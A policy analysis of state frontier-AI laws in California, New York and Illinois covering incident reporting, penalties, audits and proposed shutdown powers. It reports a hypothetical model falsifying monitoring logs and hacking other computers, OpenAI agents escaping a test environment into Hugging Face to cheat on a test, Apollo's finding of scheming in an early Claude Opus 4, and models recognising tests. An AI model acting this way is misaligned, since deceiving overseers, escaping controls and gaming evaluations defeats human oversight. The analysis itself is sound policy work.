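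| Large developers publish | Safety plan; risk summaries for new models | Same | Same, plus audit findings |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
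| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The Illinois entries on penalties, enforcement and whistleblowers are based on the engrossed bill, the version that one chamber of the General Assembly passed and sent to the other.

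New York's law may be the easiest to adapt. Its new office can write rules and may consider further reporting duties, such as reporting what a company did after an incident, without new legislation. Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares, which should help with the capacity problem that states face. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable rulemaking power under SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes.

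New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts. Neither state has to judge the model safe before the developer may proceed, although the filing requirement resembles a licence. In New York, the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The state laws partly address the complaint that they create a patchwork of rules. Once an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting exists, California may accept compliance with it in place of its own rule. New York may do the same but would require a copy of each report, and Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits. Within California, SB 53 bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, a kind of limit that many state officials oppose when the federal government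 imposes it on states.

### One incident under SB 53

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased frontier model to write software. On 1 March its engineers discover that the model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it, and has used this concealment to access other computers without permission.

The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognises four kinds:

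1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

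The falsified logs look like deception of the developer. But the company has to report them only if they also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the company makes that judgment first. An optimistic manager might conclude that the model was just taking a shortcut to finish its work.

If the company decides that the incident qualifies, it has until 16 March to tell the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. It has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, for example because the model has reached the controls of a power station. SB 53 is unclear on whether a company that has called the police must also report to the Office within 15 days, though a careful company would do both.

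The report can be brief. The Office must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. SB 53 does not require the company to attach logs, give the state access to the model, or explain how it will prevent a repeat. The company may send an amended report if it learns more.

The Office must review the report. The Office or the attorney general may pass it to the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 does not let the Office or the attorney general order the company to retrain the model or switch it off. An official who thought the model was an immediate danger would have to persuade the company or find someone with authority under another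 law.

The public would probably learn very little. The incident report is exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the information combined and the names removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, the Office may have to leave out many details to stop readers from guessing which company was involved.

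### The first year

In July 2026, in the most serious incident of the law's first year, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI said its AI was looking for secret information to help it cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in and that Wiener considered the narrower law a mistake.

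The wording of the statute largely explains this. The episode caused no death, injury or catastrophe, so the only reporting category that could apply was deception of the developer. CalMatters omits that category when it describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. California could have argued that models which escape a test environment are subverting their developer's controls. OpenAI could have replied that the models attacked another company and did not deceive OpenAI, or that the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When Newsom signed the law, the Los Angeles Times gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of what companies would have to report, and the Hugging Face break-in was both.

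SB 53's incident rule has a similar gap for theft. If foreign spies copied the weights of a model that can help design a biological weapon, the rule would not require a report unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe, and by then a warning would be of little use. The federal FRONTIER Act would require developers to report stolen weights.

In August OpenAI itself said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) linked the request to the Hugging Face attack in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A large company may have mixed motives for such a request, since wider duties also burden its competitors. Newsom's September executive order sought advice on adding loss-of-control incidents, such as the Hugging Face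 attack, to the definition (Random Lengths News, 2026, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*). The recommendations he released on 18 November include wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News, 2026, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*), but the Legislature would have to change the law.

It is harder to tell whether the published safety plans have made anyone safer. The Legislature found in 2025 that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, but that not all of their voluntary reports were consistent or sufficient. SB 53 mainly made the plans binding, so counting them would overstate the law's influence. A reader can now check whether a plan covers all ten subjects, but cannot easily judge whether its thresholds are sensible, particularly where the company has removed the technical detail.

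California does not have to publish any figures on incidents before 2027. Even then, a low number could mean that developers had few serious incidents, that they failed to notice or report some, or that the definition excluded most of what went wrong. Fines will be easier to follow, because the attorney general can collect one only by suing the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that how the state handles these details matters beyond its borders.

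### What the penalties are worth

A large developer is defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum fine of $1 million is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The leading developers earn many times that minimum. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the fine would be 0.005 percent, or about 26 minutes of revenue.

Such a company takes in about $55 million a day. If skipping a safety test let it release a new model one day earlier, and that model accounted for a tenth of its sales, the extra day would bring in about $5.5 million. The company could pay the maximum fine and still have money left over. The extra sales would also exceed New York's $3 million limit for a repeat violation, but not the $30 million limit in the original RAISE Act.

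The European Union can fine the same company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million. California would need to prove 600 separate violations to reach that sum. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a court might treat a safety plan that is missing for a month as one violation or as several. The FRONTIER Act removes this uncertainty by setting its maximum at $1 million per violation per day, so the same month could bring a fine of up to $30 million.

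A company that breaks the law risks more than a fine. To collect the fine, the attorney general has to accuse the company in open court, perhaps of ignoring its own safety plan. Business customers might then switch to another developer. A company selling shares to the public would also have to worry about investors who had relied on its safety claims.

Published plans could also help people who sue over an injury, since SB 53 leaves a company's other legal duties in place. If a developer's plan called for a safeguard and the company skipped it, an injured person could point to the plan as evidence that the company knew the safeguard was needed. Unfortunately, this gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague, as does SB 53's penalty for failing to follow it.

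Whistleblowers may matter more than the size of the fine, because an employee can reveal a violation the state would otherwise never discover. SB 53 bars frontier developers of any size from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to anyone who uses it and a report to directors and officers at least every quarter.

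The rules on proof favour the employee. Once a dismissed employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's protection also doesn't cover statements to the press. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could "kill all humans", his claim was much broader than the disclosures SB 53 is meant to protect, and he made it to a different audience.

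### Does disclosure make a dangerous model less likely?

The main objection to these laws is that a developer can obey them and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer's safety plan rules out releasing any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and its next model can do that. SB 53 lets the developer revise the plan and gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The developer could apparently change the rule, release the model the same day with the required risk summaries, and explain the change a month later.

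Industry groups argued that SB 53 demanded too much of developers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that developers would have to spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms. That complaint is less persuasive after the Hugging Face incident, although that was a break-in, far short of mass death.

The legislators behind the three laws do not think the laws are sufficient. On 4 September 2026, Wiener, New York's Alex Bores and Illinois's Daniel Didech asked the leading developers to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. KTVU reported that the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not want the agreement to replace legislation.

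The best reply to the objection is that a binding promise is still useful. Before SB 53, a company could quietly drop a safety test it had promised to run. Now it has to run the test or publicly change its plan and explain why, and it risks a penalty if it misleads people about what it did. Competitors, journalists and legislators can use that information. A disclosure law is also easier to defend in court than a ban, and it doesn't require a state with few experts of its own to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

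Supporters also argue that governments will learn from incident reports what stronger rules should contain. The Hugging Face case supports this argument only in part. It led California to reconsider its law, but the public learned of the attack because Hugging Face announced it, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. If the victim had kept quiet, the state might not have learned of the attack.

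A government that wants to prevent rare disasters must learn mostly from near misses. American pilots have been able to report theirs confidentially to NASA since 1976, and those reports reveal hazards before anyone dies. Under SB 53, developers mostly have to report incidents only after someone is injured. Requiring them to report stolen weights and escapes from test environments, even when nobody is hurt, would probably reduce catastrophic risk more than multiplying the fine by ten, since a company can't be fined for failing to report something it was never required to report.

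## Independent testing and auditing under state law

SB 53 lets each developer judge whether its model is dangerous and whether it has followed its own safety plan. A state could check those judgments by building a laboratory and hiring scientists, or by relying on private inspectors, as states already do in other fields. In California's vehicle emissions programme, the state sets pollution limits and licenses private garages to run the test. The driver usually chooses the garage and pays it. The mechanic can examine the whole car, and the equipment sends the result to the state. If the car fails, the owner generally can't renew its registration until it passes.

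A legislature designing an AI audit has to decide who sets the standard, who approves the auditor, who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may examine, who reads the findings, and what happens if a company fails. It also has to decide which kind of check it wants, because people use "audit" to mean two different things. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company has done what the law and its own plan require, mostly by reading records and interviewing staff. In a model evaluation, the tester uses the model to find out what it can do, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A company with a dangerous model could pass a compliance audit if it had followed the law and its plan.

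### Illinois requires a compliance audit

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the Illinois Act is the only one of the three state laws on frontier developers to require an audit. The duty to audit yearly starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The company chooses the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

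The Act limits the audit to compliance with its section on safety plans and risk summaries, although Skadden describes it as covering compliance with the Act. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, but an auditor could still examine part of it because the company must explain in its safety plan how it identifies and responds to incidents. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the plan.

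The company must let the auditor see all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The Act does not mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that running the model is the only way to check a particular claim, but the company could dispute that.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact that version too, so the auditor sees more than the state does. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex. The Illinois Act exempts any unredacted copy in officials' possession from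 public-records requests, which suggests that they may still obtain a full report in some other way, perhaps during a lawsuit.

A company isn't penalized for an unfavorable audit report alone, and it doesn't have to accept the auditor's recommendations. But a company that breaks its own safety plan violates the law, so a report describing a breach gives the attorney general grounds to sue. Failing to commission the audit carries the same fines as breaking the plan.

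The first audits under Illinois's law may reveal little, because the safety plan and audit requirements take effect on the same day. An auditor hired in January 2028 would have little record of compliance in Illinois to examine, although most large developers will have had a similar plan under California's law since 2026.

### California regulates the auditors

California nearly became the first state to require audits. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required yearly compliance audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give AI auditing, which a California Assembly committee analysis called a "nascent industry," time to grow. Legislators later removed the requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to another Assembly analysis. The two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 instead regulate people who offer audits.

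SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for recognition. The criteria must take account of technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies an IVO assesses. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over false statements or poor cybersecurity.

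Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods for testing AI models, and the agency decides whether to recognise the applicant, so the agency does not have to write any tests itself. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, but the enacted law has no commission.

SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers do get a modest legal incentive to take part. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The developer could cite the audit to show that it had taken care, and the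 injured person could reply that the auditor never tested for the danger in question. Unfortunately, developers that expect a bad result have the least reason to volunteer for an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the same agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors only have to supply contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of the standards they use. The agency must make clear that a listing is not an endorsement.

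Under AB 1405, registered auditors may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who was an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months and had a material role there in the subject of the audit. They must keep their evidence for ten years and tell the company what they did not assess and where they lacked access. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. But the audit report goes to the company that paid for it, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

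The two laws don't fit together neatly. SB 813 defines an IVO as an auditor that conducts compliance audits, but lets an IVO register without conducting them. Someone who only tests whether a model can help with a bioweapon may fall outside AB 1405 altogether, because such a test isn't really an audit of internal controls. The agency may be able to clear this up in regulations, and it may have to do so early because, according to Random Length News, Newsom told agencies to fast-track both laws in a September executive order.

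### The November 2026 recommendations

The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November would make outside checks compulsory for major developers and extend them to the models themselves. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn those standards into tests, carry out ongoing assessments with sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. Testing would cover training and development as well as release.

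The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. More tentatively, the report recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, CalMatters reported. Companies would still pay for the evaluations, and a surcharge on their fees would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The Legislature would have to pass all of these measures, as well as the report's separate proposal for emergency shutdowns.

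| | Illinois Act, from 2028 | SB 813 | AB 1405, from 2029 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No | Yes |
| Standard | General auditing standards, the Act and the company's own plan | Methods that each IVO proposes | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | State standards, which IVOs turn into tests |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | State agency | State agency registers it | State licenses it |
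| Who chooses and pays? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer pays; state might choose |
| Access | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | Not specified | Not specified, but the auditor must disclose gaps | Sufficient access to models |
| Who receives the findings? | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | Not specified | Developer | Regulators, without redactions |

### When the audited company pays

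Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created a board to inspect audit firms.

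Companies still pay their auditors, who still make mistakes. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in about 46 percent of the audits it reviewed, though it had deliberately chosen many risky ones. This is a reason to inspect auditors as well as license them. AB 1405 lets the agency investigate after a complaint but does not require routine inspections.

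The Legislature also weakened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted text bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit, so they can start negotiating for one as soon as their work on the audit ends.

Fees are only part of the problem, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access can feel pressure even if the developer doesn't pay it. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations.

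The best evidence for having the state assign auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Its pollution regulator required factories to hire private auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. For some plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their plants reduced pollution.

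The experiment tested those changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much assignment would achieve alone. The approach would also be harder to copy for frontier AI. Gujarat had many auditors, and a second person could measure the same chimney with the same instrument, while California might have only two or three qualified evaluators for a given test. Still, assignment would address Saurous's concern directly, because an evaluator would no longer need the developer's goodwill to get the next job. It would also require only a small state office, which could appeal to legislators in Utah. According to Keith, Fiefia told the December panel that they were weighing how to prevent conflicts of interest without expanding government.

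### What an audit would measure

Schruers, who represents technology companies, told the same panel that legislators must first define what an AI audit measures and which standards a company has to meet. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed AB 1405 on similar grounds, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber's witness called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards or professional framework for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust".

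This objection is much stronger against model evaluations than against compliance audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests its plan promised, but there is no agreed way to establish whether a model is too dangerous to release. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. If one evaluator gives a novice an afternoon with a chatbot, and another gives a trained biologist a month with a version that never refuses, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model helps people make pathogens, and both could be right about what they tested.

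ISO standards solve only part of this problem. ISO's 2023 standard for managing AI, for example, covers how an organisation runs its processes. That is useful for a compliance audit, but the standard doesn't set a limit on how much help an AI model may give with a biological weapon.

Supporters of audits reply that standards can develop alongside them. SB 813 takes this approach, requiring working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and requiring the agency to keep revising its criteria. AB 1405 requires auditors to use widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so compliance audits can begin before a complete set exists.

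The history of accounting supports this reply, but it also shows that audits done before standards exist can miss large frauds. Congress began requiring companies selling new securities to publish independently certified accounts in 1933, more than a decade before American accountants adopted a general set of auditing standards in the late 1940s. In the meantime, investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported roughly $20 million in inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the warehouses or confirmed the debts with the supposed customers. After the scandal broke in 1938, the profession made both checks normal practice.

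Accountants could learn from a fraud, but a pandemic would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn how to test AI models. That danger is a poor reason to delay audits until the tests improve, since developers would release the models anyway. A state could require compliance audits now and have evaluators report what they tested and found, without a pass or fail grade, until evaluators agree on better measures.

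### Skill and access

Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, but outside testers have found serious problems. In 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic alone decided whether to release the model. It published the advice and released a later version, which it said had fixed the underlying problem. Under the November recommendations, regulators would receive such a finding directly.

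A developer may give evaluators good access only on certain conditions. For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI shared confidential information about the model, but its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. A statute could avoid this arrangement by giving evaluators a right to the information and requiring them to send their full findings to the state, with a separate version for the public.

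Evaluators also need to see how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars on the road. An AI model might change its behaviour during tests without anyone planning it. In 2025 tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it thought it was being tested. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers could easily miss such a change, so a right of access should include the model's internal reasoning and records of ordinary use.

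Accountants could help with the shortage of compliance auditors. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet its rules on independence and report contents by following their own profession's standards, so large accounting firms could enter the market quickly. These firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, but they would need to hire biologists and security researchers to evaluate a model.

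The state needs some expertise of its own, even if private bodies run every test. Officials have to decide which IVOs to recognise and, under the recommendations, assess any unredacted finding that a model could help someone build a weapon. SB 813 includes no appropriation, so the Government Operations Agency will have to staff this work from its existing budget or ask the Legislature for money.

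## State power to stop a model or limit AI-driven AI development

Suppose an evaluator tells California officials that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and is attacking hospital computers, and the developer refuses to shut it down. As of early December 2026, no California law specifically lets those officials order a shutdown. A state report published in November proposes such a power. Until the Legislature creates it, the governor and the attorney general would have to rely on general laws written for other dangers.

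### Emergency powers and injunctions

The governor's broadest power comes from the California Emergency Services Act. It lets him proclaim a state of emergency when there is "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property" that is too large for a single county to handle. The Act's examples include fires, epidemics and cyberterrorism. During an emergency the governor can use all of the state's police power in the affected area, and his orders have the force of law. Governor Gavin Newsom used the Act in March 2020 to order Californians to stay at home.

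Because the Act requires a peril that already exists, it would fit an AI agent that was attacking hospitals fairly well, but it would be a poor fit for a model that might help someone build a weapon next year. The penalty for disobeying an emergency order is also small, at most a $1,000 fine and six months in jail, although executives would probably take the jail term seriously.

The attorney general could instead ask a judge for an injunction under the state's unfair business practices law or its public nuisance law. In an urgent case, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, but the state has to present evidence, and SB 53's brief incident reports would provide little of it. A contested injunction takes longer. California sued Uber and Lyft on 5 May 2020 for treating their drivers as contractors. A judge granted an injunction on 10 August, but an appeals court put it on hold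 before it took effect. A dispute about what a secret model can do would probably be harder to resolve quickly.

### The September order and the November report

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. He conceded in his veto letter that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if it was based on evidence (Stein and Harris, 2025, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*).

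On 18 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order giving two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order raised the question of whether a mandatory "kill switch" would be feasible and effective, with outsiders checking continually that it worked. The order did not require any company to install one.

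The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report by the Government Operations Agency. The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the experts, who include Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The report covers only catastrophic risk, and its recommendations are not binding.

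### How a shutdown order would work

The phrase "kill switch" suggests a button in a government office. The report actually proposes a legal order, which the company would have to carry out. The following steps combine accounts by UA.News, CalMatters and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*:

1. Before any emergency, the developer plans with its cloud providers how to stop training, disable AI agents and cut off access. It has to demonstrate that it can shut its models down, and outside testers check regularly that a model cannot resist or copy itself to other servers.
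2. If something goes wrong, the developer has to contain it first. It reports critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the present 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.
3. The state may step in if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control.
4. The order takes effect immediately, but officials must choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
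5. The developer can challenge the order and ask a judge to suspend it, but must obey in the meantime.
6. Officials lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates and updates its safety guidance.

The fifth step is the biggest legal change because the model would be off while the company tried to persuade a judge, rather than running, as it does now, while the attorney general tries to persuade one.

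The trigger suits loss of control better than misuse. An agent attacking hospitals is an imminent threat, but a chatbot that could teach a novice to make a pathogen may not be, if nobody is known to be trying to make one. The state would have to deal with that chatbot mainly through its proposed standards and tests before release.

News reports differ on which companies the power would cover. CalMatters described a power over companies that refuse to act, while Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* included companies that cannot act. The difference matters because an order to stop a model is useless if the company has lost control of it. The state would then need to reach whoever runs the servers.

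Another weakness is speed, since even a 48-hour deadline could be too long for an attack that software agents finish over a weekend. The report also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which might get some warnings to the state sooner.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

As the governor summarized it, recursive self-improvement means that a model designs its own successor without human input. The fear is that each new model would help build the next one faster than people could test it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reported early signs of this in existing systems, which were already speeding up AI development.

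The November report recommends requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and giving the state authority to cap that work if it creates a material risk of catastrophe. The state would hold this authority in reserve. The report states, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign page AI Special Session's *Newsom* quotes this passage and disagrees, calling for a cap now because the danger may become clear too late. Some descriptions overstate the proposal. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), for instance, recounts praise from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, for a "ban" on recursive self-improvement.

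Compliance with a cap would be hard to measure. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and the state lets it use 10 percent of them for AI research by AI. The company could have agents design thousands of experiments and ask an employee to approve each one with a click. It might then claim that a human had directed the work, so none of the chips used for it counted toward the cap. In a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, since officials would struggle to set a sensible cap without knowing how much computing power companies use for this work today.

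On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that could make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. This rule might be easier to check, because an inspector could compare two dates in a company's records instead of classifying every experiment. The law would still have to define a "new" model, because companies often update a model many times.

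### Draft bills and a new governor

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. He could call a special session but told journalists, "I need a partner," according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Legislative leaders had made no public commitment by then.

A week later Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but he did not name them. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentioned two proposals already in circulation: a bill by Senator Josh Becker on the pace of AI development and one by Senator Jerry McNerney on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also planned another executive order for the following week, so that agencies could prepare for laws the Legislature had not yet passed. Such an order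 can speed up hiring and planning, but it cannot create the shutdown power.

The new Legislature was unlikely to pass a law when it met on 7 December. Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, told KALW that members had scheduled only an organising session of about two hours before a recess until 4 January (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). All bills from the previous session had already lapsed.

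January is therefore the realistic starting point. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January, has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. He has not committed to some details, such as the cap on automated research.

A special session would save less time than has been argued. CalMatters reported that laws passed in one could take effect immediately, but the state constitution allows this only for urgency bills, which need a two-thirds vote in each house. Urgency bills passed in a regular session can also take effect immediately, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. A special session would mainly save the 30 days that a bill normally has to wait before its first committee hearing.

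### A San Francisco company with servers in Texas

Suppose the California Legislature enacts the shutdown power. A company headquartered in San Francisco runs a model on rented servers in Texas and sells access to users everywhere. The model's agents begin attacking power companies, and California orders the company to stop the model.

California has strong power over the company itself because its headquarters are in San Francisco. A California court can hear almost any case against the company and can enforce an order without acting in Texas. In *Massie v. Watts* (1810), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a court with authority over a person can order that person to deal with property in another state. If engineers in San Francisco can stop the model with a typed command, a judge can order the company to have them do so, fine the company for each day it refuses, and jail executives who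 defy the order.

| Target | What could California do? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and engineers in San Francisco | Order them to act, and punish refusal | They may have lost control of the model |
| Offices and computers in San Francisco | Inspect them and seize evidence, normally with a warrant | The model runs elsewhere |
| Users in California | Make the company cut off their access | Attackers and escaped agents may be elsewhere |
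| Commands sent from San Francisco to Texas | Probably forbid those that keep the model running | The company will say California is regulating Texas |
| Servers and cloud staff in Texas | Almost nothing directly | Texas need not enforce a California agency's order |
| Users in other states | Affect them only indirectly | Constitutional protection of interstate commerce |

The difficult legal question is whether California may switch the model off for everyone. An order to stop serving customers in Ohio would probably violate the dormant Commerce Clause. An order that staff in San Francisco stop running a dangerous model regulates conduct inside California, but it would also cut off users in Ohio. The company would argue that this amounts to banning the model in Ohio. The state has the better argument if it can show that the attack threatens Californians and that blocking only users in California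 would not stop it.

The Texas servers become crucial if the San Francisco staff have lost control. California inspectors cannot enter a Texas data centre and unplug it, and the cloud company may have its headquarters in a third state. Planning with cloud providers is therefore one of the most useful parts of the November report. If the cloud company has agreed in its contract to cut off the developer's machines on a valid order, California does not need help from Texas officials. The Legislature should make developers obtain that agreement before training begins.

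A state would lose most of its power to stop a model once the weights were public, because anyone with enough computing power could run a copy. California could order the company to stop distributing the weights, subject to the First Amendment, but it could not recall copies in Berlin or Singapore. Al Bayan reported that the state's own authors acknowledged how hard it is to stop models on outside servers. A state worried about such a model therefore has to act before the weights are public. Doing so would revive a dispute over SB 1047, a bill that critics feared would crush open-source development, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

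If an AI company moves its headquarters from California to Austin, California can still regulate what the company sells to Californians and what its remaining staff do in the state, but it would lose most of its influence over training. Wiblin argues in the podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers could not realistically move all their researchers within months. That is persuasive for a whole workforce, but a company could much more quickly transfer one team or let a Texas subsidiary operate the model. Wiblin's argument also depends on his view that full recursive self-improvement might be possible by the summer of 2027. If it takes five years, companies will have plenty of time to leave.

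### Mistakes, expertise and federal users

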